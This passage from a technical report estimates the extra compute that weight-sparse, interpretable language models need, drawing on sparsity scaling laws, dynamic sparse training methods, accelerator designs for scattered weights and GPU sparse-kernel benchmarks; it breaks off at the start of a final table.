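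In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the sparsest models in this line of work. Their networks were sparse from the first training step, at sparsities of up to 93.75%. Their constants imply that *r* is 0.62 at 50% sparsity and 0.45 at 93.75%. Most of the gain comes at lower sparsities, and *r* barely changes between 87.5% and 93.75%. In some of their experiments, the loss even rose slightly at the highest sparsities. They suggest that a sparser model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible connections to choose from, but that limited text is not enough to exploit them.

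Even at 93.75% sparsity, one weight in 16 is nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The next table shows the results of extrapolating the three formulas to 99.9% sparsity. For the formula based on average size, the calculation assumes that the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs.

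| Law | Highest sparsity tested | *r* there | *r* stretched to 99.9% | Cost if run as dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues, 2023 | 87.5% | 0.38 | 0.28 | 280 times |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.004 | 4 times |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 93.75% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 500 times |

The laws roughly agree where researchers tested them, but at 99.9% sparsity their values of *r* differ by a factor of more than 100. The law based on average size must fail before that point, since the fourfold increase it predicts is far smaller than the one Gao and colleagues observed. Its derivation ignores the damage from each round of pruning. That was reasonable at 80% sparsity, where the models recovered, but a model left with a thousandth of its weights probably cannot retain most of what it learned while dense.

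The other two predictions fall within the range of 100 to 1,000. This is evidence that *r* is below 1 and that most of the extra compute goes to multiplying by zero, but it is weak because the formulas may also fail when extrapolated this far. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when they kept only one weight in 64, and their formula cannot reproduce this because it always predicts that greater sparsity helps.

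Gao and colleagues also impose restrictions that these studies did not, to make their models readable. They let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero and use very small attention heads of 16 channels each. These restrictions may raise *r* by an amount that a scaling law for ordinary sparse models cannot predict.

Sparse models look better still when training text is scarce and the model has to read it several times. Wu and colleagues calculate from their fitted law that with 1.3 billion distinct tokens, a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match the best dense model, which has 2.6 billion weights. This makes *r* about 0.26, and the sparse model needs about an eighth of the training compute if the chip skips every zero. The comparison favors sparsity because the dense model is at the lowest loss it can reach with that text, where extra compute barely helps. A slightly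 worse dense model would need much less compute. The best sparsity for saving compute was only about 60 to 75%, far too low for a person to trace every connection.

### Why training is harder to cheapen than use

Running a finished model takes one multiplication by each weight matrix. Training takes three matrix products of roughly equal size. Let *X* hold the inputs to a layer for a batch of tokens, *W* the layer's weights, and *G* the gradient at the layer's output, which shows how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. The training program then computes:

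1. *WX*, the layer's output.
2. *W*<sup>T</sup>*G*, the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs.
3. *GX*<sup>T</sup>, the gradient for the weights, which determines how to adjust them.

The first two products contain the sparse matrix *W*, so a suitable chip could skip most of the multiplications in them. The third multiplies two matrices that are mostly nonzero and produces a value for every position in *W*, including the empty ones. Even if the first two products took no time, the third would remain, so a training step could be at most three times faster.

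In the cost model, training with a full weight gradient takes *r*(2/*e* + 1/*d*)/3 times as much compute as training the dense model. With *r* = 1, a density of *d* = 0.001 and an ideal chip (*e* = 1), the ratio is 334. The same chip could run the finished model with the same compute as the dense one.

The program needs the full gradient only to decide which empty positions should receive new connections, and can adjust the existing ones without it. Gao and colleagues, who choose among all positions after each step, think a program could approximate this choice or spread the work over many steps.

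The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight adjustments, adds more dense overhead. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Gao and colleagues keep these for every weight, including the zeros, which at a density of 0.001 means 2,000 stored averages for each nonzero weight. They tried keeping only the most important averages, but the models always trained noticeably worse. Optimizers that store less, such as plain gradient descent or Adafactor, are possible alternatives.

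Starting from a dense network also adds compute. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even a chip that skipped every zero in all three products would cut training compute only by a factor of four. For the largest and sparsest models, where the reduction takes up 80% of the run, the factor would be only 2.5. Gao and colleagues found that a gradual reduction helps substantially, but they have also reached a similar final loss with schedules that remove most of the weights in the first few steps, so this extra compute may be avoidable.

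Choosing which weights to keep also takes time, because the standard routine for finding the largest values in a matrix sorts them, which is slow. Gao and colleagues sped this up considerably by searching for a cutoff value instead. They think an approximate cutoff would be good enough for most of training, as long as the last few steps are exact. An approximate method they tried early on made training worse because it divided the matrix into groups that lined up with its rows, which imposed an unintended pattern on the weights.

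Dead neurons and badly placed connections are a different problem because they raise *r*. A neuron that never activates contributes nothing, but its weights still use up part of the limited supply of nonzero weights. A connection placed where it does little good also wastes part of that supply. A faster chip would not fix either problem, but a better training method could, for example by resetting dead neurons so that they can learn. The part of the overhead that hardware cannot remove may therefore still fall.

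### Keeping the network sparse throughout training

Dynamic sparse training avoids the dense start by keeping the network sparse from the first step. Every so often, the program removes some of the smallest weights and opens the same number of new connections elsewhere. SET (2018) chooses the new connections at random, while RigL (2020) opens them where the gradient is largest. RigL needs the full weight gradient only when it changes connections, and can otherwise compute the gradient for existing weights alone. Top-KAST (2021) keeps a full set of weights in the computer's ordinary memory, outside the GPU, while the network uses only the largest.

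Suppose again that *r* = 1, the density is 0.001 and the chip is ideal. If the program computes the full gradient once every 100 steps, training takes about 4.3 times as much compute as training the dense model, instead of 334 times. If it chooses new connections at random, it never needs the full gradient, and the two models take the same compute to train.

Random connections seem to work about as well as chosen ones, at least at moderate sparsity. Wu and colleagues found that SET and RigL performed similarly, and used SET because RigL took nearly twice as much compute. Frantar and colleagues earlier found RigL no better than gradually removing weights from a dense network, and more sensitive to its settings. But random search probably gets harder as networks get sparser. At 50% sparsity there is one empty position for every nonzero weight, and at 99.9% there are 999, so a random guess is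 less likely to find one of the best.

*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in how these methods work with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of the weight's gradients. A new connection has no gradient history, so its first adjustment is about three times the intended maximum. As a result, the loss jumped after each round of new connections. The paper's method, SMET, gives each new weight its own step counter, raises its step size gradually over about ten steps, and uses a larger step size in sparser networks.

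The comparison used a language model with 350 million positions, trained on 2.6 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Fixed connections are those the program chose at the start and never changed.

| Density | Fixed connections | RigL | SET | SMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.90 | 25.75 | 24.71 | 21.61 |
| 0.3 | 23.55 | 27.83 | 26.38 | 22.93 |
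| 0.2 | 25.40 | 28.85 | 27.87 | 23.93 |
| 0.1 | 27.44 | 29.90 | 28.96 | 25.85 |

Both older methods did worse than keeping the connections fixed when they lacked the correction, but with it, changing the connections helped at every density. The optimizer may therefore explain some of the earlier disappointing results for dynamic sparse training.

SMET also stores gradients and running averages only for nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues could not do this without harming their models, perhaps because the two methods choose new connections differently. Gao and colleagues' method chooses which zero weights to make nonzero by the size of their next updates. Those updates depend on the weights' running averages, so deleting the averages removes information the method uses. SMET chooses new connections at random, so it does not need running averages for zero weights.

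Xiao and colleagues also report that larger models lose less from sparsity. At a density of 0.1, their model with a billion weight positions was only slightly worse than a dense one. But they trained both on 5.2 billion tokens, which is about 5 per weight for the dense model, compared with the 20 or so recommended under the Chinchilla law. A dense model with so little training does not make full use of its weights, so removing most of them does less harm than it would after longer training. SMET saves memory but not necessarily time. Its creators say that faster training still depends on better hardware and software for scattered weights.

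Another approach is to restrict where connections can go. The method in *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) places the nonzero weights along diagonals of the matrix, which a specialised kernel can process faster than scattered ones. It gave lower perplexity than other dynamic methods on two sizes of GPT-2 at sparsities of 40 to 90%, and its advantage grew with sparsity. Each unit still has few connections, so this pattern may suit readable networks better than dense blocks do. However, the experiments measured only performance and speed.

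None of these experiments uses a density *d* below 0.06, and even basic settings such as the step size may not carry over to 0.001. Xiao and colleagues increase the step size in proportion to 1/√*d*, while Wu and colleagues found that 1/*d* worked best. Jin and colleagues got good results with the same step size as for a dense model. At a density of 0.1, the step sizes from these rules differ by at most a factor of 10, but at 0.001 they would be 32 times the dense model's step size, 1,000 times it, or equal to it.

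This work has not yet much reduced the compute that readable models need. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute than ordinary training.

### Converting the cost into years

If dense models keep getting cheaper, a constant cost ratio can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At this rate, models that cost 100 times as much as dense ones trail them by about 1.8 years (log 100 / log 13), and models that cost 1,000 times as much trail by about 2.7 years. If better chips and training methods removed all the work on zeros and left *r* = 5, the delay would be about seven months.

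Other estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold fall on a harder set. It also cites an estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay at 100 times the cost | Delay at 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
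| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

The conversion is only a rough guide, because it uses the falling costs of weight-dense models, and sparse models may not benefit equally. For example, smaller number formats save less space in sparse models. Frantar and colleagues found in 2025 that a dense language model with 4-bit weights takes up 3.7 times less space than a 16-bit model of equal loss. A sparse model like those of Gao and colleagues also needs 11 bits to store each nonzero weight's position. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights therefore reduces the storage per nonzero weight from 27 bits to 15, a factor of only 1.8, even if the smaller weights work just as well.

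More training data is another improvement that developers may not be able to use fully while keeping a sparse model readable, because it made the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models larger.

The price estimates also cover only the cost of running models, while the ratio of 100 to 1,000 applies to training as well. The conversion assumes that sparse training works at any size. Taken literally, a delay of 1.8 to 2.7 years means that a developer with one of today's largest budgets could build a readable model as capable as the best of early 2025 or spring 2024. But the series of readable models that Gao and colleagues propose would stop at the level of GPT-3.

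## Physical limits on computing with scattered weights

An ideal chip would skip every zero without losing speed, so its sparse efficiency *e* would be 1. Gao and colleagues argue that no one can build such a chip, because scattered weights need extra wiring, which takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. They are right that *e* must be below 1, but they do not show how far below. Published chip designs suggest values of about 0.1 to 0.3 when arithmetic is the limit. When memory is the limit, the wiring matters little, and the main overhead is storing each weight's position.

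### The wiring argument

The argument applies to any chip, not only to GPUs. A chip that moves scattered weights in tiles moves mostly zeros. To avoid this, it has to deliver each nonzero weight individually. Any weight may multiply any input, and the product may be added to any output, so the chip needs paths between every place that stores a number and every circuit that might use it. A chip designed for dense weights can omit most of these paths and fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area.

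The dense design that Gao and colleagues use for comparison is the systolic array, a grid of small cells that each multiply and add. Google's TPU chips use one. As Yang, Emer and Sanchez, in *Trapezoid*, describe it, the array works as follows:

1. Each cell loads one weight and keeps it.
2. The inputs for one token enter at the top, one per column, and move down one row at a time, so that every row uses them in turn.
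3. Each cell multiplies its weight by the passing input, adds the product to a running sum and hands the sum to the next cell in its row. The finished output leaves at the end of the row.

A grid of 128 by 128 cells performs 16,384 multiplications per clock cycle, while only 128 inputs enter and 128 outputs leave. Doubling each side quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the inputs and outputs. Each cell connects only to its neighbours, so the wires are short and most of the array's area can go to arithmetic.

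A zero weight takes up a cell just as a nonzero weight does, so at a density of 0.001, only about 16 of the array's 16,384 cells would do useful work at any time. Loading only the nonzero weights would keep every cell busy, but neighbouring cells would then need different inputs, and the array could no longer pass one input down a whole column.

### What routing adds to a chip

The research design in *SIGMA* (Qin, Samajdar and colleagues, 2020) packs the nonzero weights together. It has 16,384 multipliers in groups of 128. Each group has a Benes network, made of layers of two-way switches, which can carry any input to any multiplier without two inputs blocking each other. A network with 128 inputs and outputs needs 15 layers of 128 switches, or 1,920 switches. For the same job, a crossbar, which has a switch wherever an input line crosses an output line, would need 16,384. A second network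 adds up the products that belong to the same output, however many there are.

The two networks make SIGMA's compute array 37.7% larger than a systolic array with the same number of multipliers, and roughly double its power use. This is a modest overhead for any-to-any wiring. Qin and colleagues found that on matrices where about 80% of the weights were zero, SIGMA did useful work at 40% of its peak rate on average, compared with less than 10% for the systolic array. Per unit of area, SIGMA reached about 29% of the rate of a fully busy systolic array.

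SCNN, an earlier design for image networks (Parashar, Rhu and colleagues, 2017), devotes far more of its area to routing. Each of its 64 processing elements multiplies four weights by four activations in all 16 combinations. A crossbar then sends the products to 32 small memory banks, which add them to the right outputs.

| Part of one SCNN element | Area (mm²) |
|---|---|
| 16 multipliers | 0.008 |
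| Crossbar | 0.026 |
| Memory banks for the sums | 0.036 |
| Memory for activations | 0.031 |
| Everything else | 0.023 |

The crossbar takes up more than three times as much area as the multipliers. But a dense chip needs memory too, so the whole SCNN chip is only 34% larger than a dense one with the same number of multipliers. In a simulation with 10% of the weights and 10% of the activations nonzero, SCNN was 24 times faster than the dense chip. Only one multiplication in 100 is useful at these densities, so a perfect design would have been 100 times faster. Per unit of area, SCNN achieved about 18% of that ideal speedup. It fell short partly because it often had too few nonzero values to fill its multipliers.

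*VUSA* (2025) describes a systolic array that saves area instead of adding it. It has fewer physical multipliers than a standard array and relies on some of the weights being zero.

### Multiplying by zero can be cheaper than avoiding it

In *Sparse-on-Dense*, Yoon, Ryu and Kim (2026) asked whether a designer should use chip area for routing at all. Their chip stores weights in compressed form to save memory, but restores the zeros just before an ordinary systolic array, which multiplies by them. The circuit that restores the zeros adds only about 2% to the array's area.

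At densities typical of pruned networks, this chip did 3.1 to 5.8 times as much work per unit of area as SCNN and 1.9 to 9.7 times as much as SIGMA. The result for SIGMA contradicts Qin and colleagues, who found SIGMA about five times better per unit of area than a systolic array. Yoon and colleagues attribute SIGMA's poor result mainly to the circuits that match nonzero weights with their inputs, which could not keep up with the multipliers. The 29% calculated from SIGMA's original results may therefore be too optimistic.

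ESE, a 2017 design for speech recognition, did better. It multiplies sparse weights by dense inputs, which is closer to what a weight-sparse language model needs. The systolic array still did more useful work per unit of area at densities above 0.2, but at 0.1 ESE did 1.8 times as much as the array. Only a tenth of the array's multiplications are useful at that density, so for the same area ESE performed useful operations at 18% of the array's full rate.

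This advantage should grow quickly as density falls, because the systolic array's useful work shrinks in proportion to density. If ESE kept the same speed per nonzero weight, it would be 18 times as fast as an equally large systolic array at a density of 0.01, and 180 times as fast at 0.001. Yoon and colleagues tested a pruned version of BERT, an older language model, whose layers had densities of 0.01 to 0.22. ESE did more work per unit of area on average than the systolic array in that test. Their conclusion that dense arrays use area better therefore does not extend to networks as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues.

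### Designs for very sparse matrices

Scientists and engineers often work with matrices in which less than 1% of the values are nonzero, and several research chips are designed for them. According to Yang and colleagues, multipliers and adders take up less than 5–10% of the area of such chips. The rest is mostly memory and circuits for following lists of nonzero positions. In the dense chip that Yoon and colleagues used for comparison, logic takes up about 45% of the area and on-chip memory the rest. These shares suggest that a chip for very sparse matrices has at least five to nine times less arithmetic per unit of area.

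These chips usually multiply two very sparse matrices, which is harder than the multiplication a language model requires. When a model processes many tokens at once, only the weights are very sparse. Trapezoid, the design by Yang and colleagues, has a separate mode for this case. The mode takes one nonzero weight, fetches the matching row of activations (one number per token), and multiplies the whole row by that weight. All the products belong to the same row of outputs.

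This weakens the wiring argument, because the chip can use one address to find the activations for many tokens and route them together. The limit is then how fast on-chip memory can supply them. Trapezoid's memory delivers 16 numbers per cycle to each row of 128 multipliers, so a row performs 16 multiplications per cycle instead of the 128 it performs on dense matrices. Trapezoid's *e* is therefore at most 0.125. A wider path from memory would raise this figure but take up more area.

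| Design | Nonzero weights | Activations | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | About 20% | Partly zero | 0.29 |
| SCNN | 10% | 10% nonzero | 0.18 |
| ESE | 10% | Dense | 0.18 |
| Trapezoid | Below 1% | Dense | At most 0.125 |

The first three values compare chips or compute arrays of equal area, and the last compares two modes of the same chip. All come from simulations or design specifications. They imply that a sparse model with as many nonzero weights as its dense equivalent (*r* = 1) would need about 3 to 8 times the dense model's computing resources. At a density of 0.001, it would need 1,000 times as much if the chip processed all the zeros.

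### Wide layers and uneven work

At a density of 0.001, a chip also gets less use out of each activation. A dense layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. A sparse layer with the same number of nonzero weights has about 65,000 inputs and 65,000 outputs. Each of its inputs takes part in about 65 multiplications per token instead of 2,048, so the chip has to move 32 times as many activations for the same amount of useful arithmetic.

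If 16-bit activations are written to main memory and read back between layers, the sparse layer performs about 32 operations per byte of memory traffic, even when the batch is so large that the weights add almost nothing to that traffic. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, so *e* could be no higher than 0.11 even with perfect routing. A chip could avoid some of this traffic by keeping activations in on-chip memory between layers, or by storing only the nonzero ones, which are about a quarter of the total in Gao and colleagues' models.

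Very sparse matrices are also harder to divide evenly among processors. The EIE design (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2016) spreads the rows of a matrix over 64 processing elements, which work through it column by column. In one test matrix, each element had an average of about one nonzero weight per column, so some had several while others had none, and the work was less balanced than in the other tests. A matrix with 65,000 rows and a density of 0.001 would give each element about the same average. Queues help, because an element that has finished one column can start on the next. EIE's elements were idle about half the time when their queues had room for only one waiting input, but with room for eight, uneven work added only about 10% to the running time.

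### The cost of storing positions

The minimum storage for the positions of the nonzero weights follows from counting the possible arrangements. If a matrix has *n* positions and a share *d* of them is nonzero, the number of bits needed to pick out one arrangement is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose *dn* positions from *n*. For a large matrix this is very close to *nH*(*d*), where *H* is the binary entropy:

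*H*(*d*) = −*d* log<sub>2</sub> *d* − (1 − *d*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *d*)

This comes to *H*(*d*)/*d* bits per nonzero weight. At low densities, that is close to log<sub>2</sub>(1/*d*) + 1.44, so halving the density adds about one bit for each one.

The last two columns of the table compare the storage for a nonzero weight and its position with the storage for a weight of the same precision in a dense matrix.

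| Density | Minimum bits for position | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.01 | 8.1 | 1.5 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.001 | 11.4 | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |

Lowering the precision of scattered weights increases the share of storage that their positions take up. With 4-bit weights and a density of 0.001, positions take up about three quarters of the storage. That figure is based on the minimum number of bits needed when every arrangement is equally likely. If the weights follow a pattern, such as blocks or diagonals, a chip can store their positions in fewer bits.

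Real formats use more bits for position data than the minimum because the chip must decode them quickly. SCNN sets aside 10 bits of position data for each 16-bit value, although the minimum is 2.9 bits at a density of 0.3, which is about the lowest density in its test networks.

Storage formats that work well at moderate densities can also be very wasteful at a density of 0.001. SIGMA stores one bit for every position to mark whether the weight there is zero. This takes 5 bits per nonzero weight at a density of 0.2 but 1,000 at 0.001. EIE stores the number of zeros before each weight in 4 bits, which can count only to 15, so it inserts a placeholder zero when a gap is longer. In a long column with a density of 0.001, it would need about 62 placeholders for every nonzero weight. A chip for very sparse networks would need more bits for each count or a list of row or column numbers.

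### The energy of moving data

Moving a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. Han and colleagues give these figures for 32-bit numbers:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Read from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read from main memory | 640 |

The figures are for chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which is now several generations old. The absolute values are out of date, but the large gap between main memory and arithmetic is still why chips are designed to reuse each number they load.

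A multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules. If a sparse design reads a new input from on-chip memory for each multiplication, the read adds 5 picojoules, roughly doubling the energy. In a systolic array with 128 rows, 128 multiplications share one read, which adds 0.04 picojoules to each, plus the energy for passing the input from cell to cell. Scattered weights therefore use more energy even if the chip has enough room for wiring. But this extra energy is far less than the energy needed to read a number from main memory.

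### Generating for one user

When a model generates text for one user, reading weights from main memory takes most of the time and energy, whether the model is sparse or dense.

At a density of 0.001, storing a 16-bit weight and its position takes at least 27.4 bits. An H100 can read about a trillion such weights per second, enough for only 2 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of the peak rate of its matrix units. A routing network matched to that read rate would serve only a small number of multipliers, so its area would hardly matter. The penalty for scattered weights could then approach the storage overhead, which is a factor of 1.7 for 16-bit weights (*e* = 0.58) and 3.9 for 4-bit weights (*e* = 0.26).

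In EIE, a chip designed for this workload, each processing element keeps its share of the weights in its own memory. A central unit broadcasts one nonzero input at a time to all the elements, and each element multiplies it by its own weights in the matching column. Because the weights stay in place, the chip doesn't need a network to route them. Memory takes up 93% of an element's area and the arithmetic unit 0.49%.

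Han and colleagues compared EIE with a GPU on nine layers from image and captioning networks. With one input at a time, EIE was on average 13 times faster than the GPU running the uncompressed layers, and used 3,400 times less energy. With batches of 64, the GPU was faster on seven of the nine layers, because it could use each weight 64 times after loading it. Some of EIE's advantage also came from 4-bit weights and from keeping all the weights on the chip, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

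Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Retrospective* that generating text for one user involves the same kind of multiplication as EIE's tests, and that reading weights is again the bottleneck. But language models with 10 to 100 billion weights are hard to fit in on-chip memory. A large sparse model would probably have to read its weights from main memory too, so it could not match EIE's energy savings.

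If the weights never change, a designer can avoid general-purpose routing. *Direct Spatial Implementation of Sparse Matrix Multipliers for Reservoir Computing* (2021) describes building a fixed sparse matrix directly into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip, which then needs wires only for the connections that exist. In the researchers' comparison with SIGMA, the design's advantage on matrices with 95% zeros shrank when the batch grew from one input to two. The approach also does not suit training, because training keeps changing the connections.

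### Large batches and training

With large batches, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so the storage overhead almost disappears. Speed then depends on how many arithmetic units fit on the chip and how quickly the right activations reach them. The wiring argument is strongest in this case, and the values of 0.1 to 0.3 apply to it. Training also has to compute the weight gradient, which stays mostly dense unless the training method changes.

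The established part of Gao and colleagues' claim is that a chip does less useful work with scattered weights than with dense ones. A sparse model does not necessarily cost more to run than an equally capable dense model, because the cost also depends on how many nonzero weights the sparse model needs. One of the scaling laws, extrapolated to a density of 0.001, gives *r* = 0.5. At that value, a sparse model generating text for one user would read about 0.9 times as much weight data as its dense equivalent at 16 bits, and 1.9 times as much at 4 bits. With large batches and Trapezoid's peak *e* of 0.125, it would cost four times as much to run. Both estimates are far below 100, but no one has measured *r* at this density, and real workloads may not reach Trapezoid's peak.

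## Benchmarks of sparse kernels on GPUs

Research chips designed for scattered weights reach a sparse efficiency *e* of about 0.1 to 0.3 when arithmetic limits speed. GPUs do worse because their matrix units cannot skip scattered zeros. On an H100, *e* cannot exceed about 0.06 in training, and the available tests suggest real kernels reach only 0.01 to 0.02. When a GPU generates text for one user, *e* is higher, about 0.3 to 0.65 in tests where 5 to 50% of the weights were nonzero.

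### The ceiling on an H100

A kernel that multiplies only the scattered nonzero weights runs on the H100's CUDA cores, which perform 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for its matrix units. When arithmetic speed is the limit, a sparse model with *r* = 1 would therefore take at least 16 times as long as its dense equivalent to process a large batch.

Sparse kernels compare better with dense ones when batches are small. If a nonzero weight and its position take up four bytes, an H100's CUDA cores can perform about 72 operations in the time it takes to read them, enough to apply the weight to 36 tokens. Up to that batch size, the sparse kernel's speed is limited by reading the weights, and *e* can be as high as 0.5, because each nonzero weight with its position takes up twice as much space as a weight in a dense matrix. Beyond it, the sparse kernel's running time grows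 in proportion to the number of tokens, while a dense kernel's stays about the same until the batch reaches about 295 tokens.

| Tokens processed together | Highest possible *e* |
|---|---|
| 1 to 36 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 0.14 |
| 295 or more | 0.06 |

These ceilings assume that the kernel runs at the chip's peak speed, which real kernels don't always do. Gao and colleagues found that the CUDA cores were faster than the matrix units only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. At a density of 1%, the two take about equally long, so *e* equals the density, about 0.01, which is a sixth of the ceiling. If *e* were also 0.01 at a density of 0.001, skipping the zeros would be ten times as fast as multiplying by them. A sparse model with *r* = 1 would then take 100 times as much GPU time as a dense one, instead of 1,000 times.

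The researchers' faster kernel for choosing which values to keep searches for a cutoff instead of sorting, and it needs very few writes to memory. It helped most with activations, because each token has its own short list of values and the GPU can process many lists in parallel. The researchers report large speedups but give no figures.

They did not train their models with any of these kernels, because that would have required reorganising their training code in a way that made new experiments slower to set up.

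### Kernels for pruned language models

Most developers of sparse kernels for language models instead aim to make existing dense models cheaper to run by removing some of their weights after training. This limits how many weights they can remove, because the model's predictions get worse. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. With the better of two pruning methods, its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.88 when 50% of the weights were removed, 10.4 at 60% and 68.8 at 70%. Kernel developers have therefore concentrated on matrices in which about half the weights are nonzero. A network trained with sparse weights from the start can work with a much smaller share of nonzero weights, but it gets little benefit from kernels designed for pruned models.

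Sputnik, a set of kernels from 2020, multiplies only the nonzero weights and uses the CUDA cores. *Flash-LLM* (2023) introduced "load as sparse, compute as dense". Its kernel reads the weights from main memory in compressed form, restores the zeros in on-chip memory, and multiplies the resulting dense tiles on the matrix units. Yoon and colleagues' chip does much the same in hardware. The method saves time when reading weights limits speed, as in text generation, but it does not reduce the arithmetic.

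This arithmetic would limit the speed of a very sparse network. For one token, an H100 takes about 295 times as long to read a dense matrix as to multiply by it, so compressing the weights can make the whole operation at most about 295 times faster. With 32 tokens, the maximum speedup is about 9 times, even if only one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

SpInfer, published in 2025, also restores dense tiles, but it records which weights are nonzero in a bitmap with one bit per weight, as SIGMA does. The bitmap takes much less space than column numbers when half the weights are nonzero, but far more at very low densities.

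### How one sparse format works

In *MACKO*, Macko and Boža (2025) designed a format for generating text one token at a time, where the GPU multiplies a matrix by a single list of inputs. The format stores the gap between each nonzero weight and the one before it, instead of a full column number. They later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *DELTA4*.

In a small example with two-bit gaps, a row has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 in columns 2, 5, 12 and 13. Two bits can represent gaps of one to four columns. The conversion program works along the row:

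1. The first weight is in column 2, so its gap from the start of the row is 2. The next is three columns further on, so its gap is 3.
2. The third weight is seven columns after the second, which is too far for two bits. The program inserts a zero in column 9, with a gap of 4, and can then reach column 12 with a gap of 3.
3. The last weight is in the next column, so its gap is 1.

The stored values are now 1, 2, 0, 3 and 4, and the gaps are 2, 3, 4, 3 and 1. A separate list records where each row begins. In practice, the format uses four-bit gaps, which can represent distances of up to 16 columns, so each 16-bit weight and its gap take up 20 bits.

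To multiply by a row, the GPU has to turn the gaps back into column numbers. A group of 32 threads, which execute the same instructions together, handles each row. Each thread loads eight weights and eight gaps and adds up its gaps. The threads then combine their sums in five rounds to find where in the row each thread's weights begin. They fetch the matching inputs, multiply them by the weights, and add up the results. This extra arithmetic adds little time, because the threads would otherwise be waiting for data.

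The amount of data the GPU must read sets an upper limit on the speedup over a dense matrix. The next table compares this limit for three ways of storing positions, calculated from Macko and Boža's formulas for randomly placed 16-bit weights. The last column gives the speedups they measured with their own format for a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

| Nonzero weights | Bitmap | Four-bit gaps | 16-bit column numbers | Measured, four-bit gaps |
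|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.96 times |
| 5% | 8.9 times | 9.0 times | 10 times | 5.62 times |
| 0.1% | 16 times | 13 times | 500 times | Not tested |

Multiplying each measured speedup by the density gives *e*, which falls from 0.65 when half the weights are nonzero to 0.28 when 5% are. At 5%, Sputnik was already faster than Macko and Boža's kernel. At a density of 0.001, Macko and Boža's format would store about 62 inserted zeros for every nonzero weight, and EIE's four-bit counts cause the same problem. The format that is fastest on pruned language models would therefore be a poor choice for readable ones, where plain column numbers allow a much higher speedup.

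The gains carry over to whole models. With half its weights removed, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights generated 98.6 tokens per second instead of 66.5, and took up 8.9 gigabytes instead of 13.6. At 90% sparsity it generated 255 tokens per second. This speedup was smaller than expected from the kernel alone, partly because the pruning method leaves the model's token tables dense, and they make up 2% of the original model but 10% of the pruned one. The speeds don't measure text quality, which suffers badly at 90% sparsity with this kind of pruning.

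### Tests with larger batches and faster memory

An H100 has much faster main memory than a consumer GPU, so a dense kernel loads its weights more quickly, which leaves a sparse kernel less time to compute the positions of its nonzero weights. Lu and colleagues report that the earlier sparse kernels they tested, including Sputnik, Flash-LLM and SpInfer, were all slower than dense multiplication on an H100 at about 50% sparsity. They did not test the format from Macko and Boža.

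Their own kernel makes the scattered weights fit the 2:4 pattern so that the matrix units can skip some of the zeros. It keeps up to two nonzero weights from each group of four where they are and moves any others into empty slots elsewhere. About 18% of the nonzero weights have to move. While the matrix units multiply one tile, the CUDA cores handle the moved weights in the next. Weights that do not fit anywhere, less than 1% of the total, go into an ordinary list that the CUDA cores process separately.

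With batches of 16 and 32 tokens, this kernel was the first to beat dense multiplication on an H100 at 50% sparsity. In a complete model with 30 billion weights, it generated 26% more text per second than SpInfer and 41% more than Flash-LLM at a batch size of 16. But it was slower than dense multiplication on the large batches used for processing a prompt. It was also slower than Flash-LLM at high sparsity, because its main layer reserves two slots for every four positions and most of these slots would hold zeros.

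*Unified Static–Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (Kim, Lee and Do, 2026) combines sparse weights with sparse activations. Its kernel, SPDP, stores the pruned weights column by column. For each token, it ignores the smallest inputs and skips the corresponding columns. The two reductions multiply, so if half the weights are nonzero and the kernel uses half the inputs, it needs only a quarter of the original weights for that token.

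The combination damages the model less than pruning weights alone. At the same perplexity, Kim and colleagues could skip 65% of the weight positions in a Llama 2 model, compared with 40% when they only pruned weights. The speedups below come from both kinds of sparsity. "Dense" refers to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for dense multiplication.

| Kernel | GPU | Nonzero weights | Tokens at once | Compared with | Speedup |
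|---|---|---|---|---|---|
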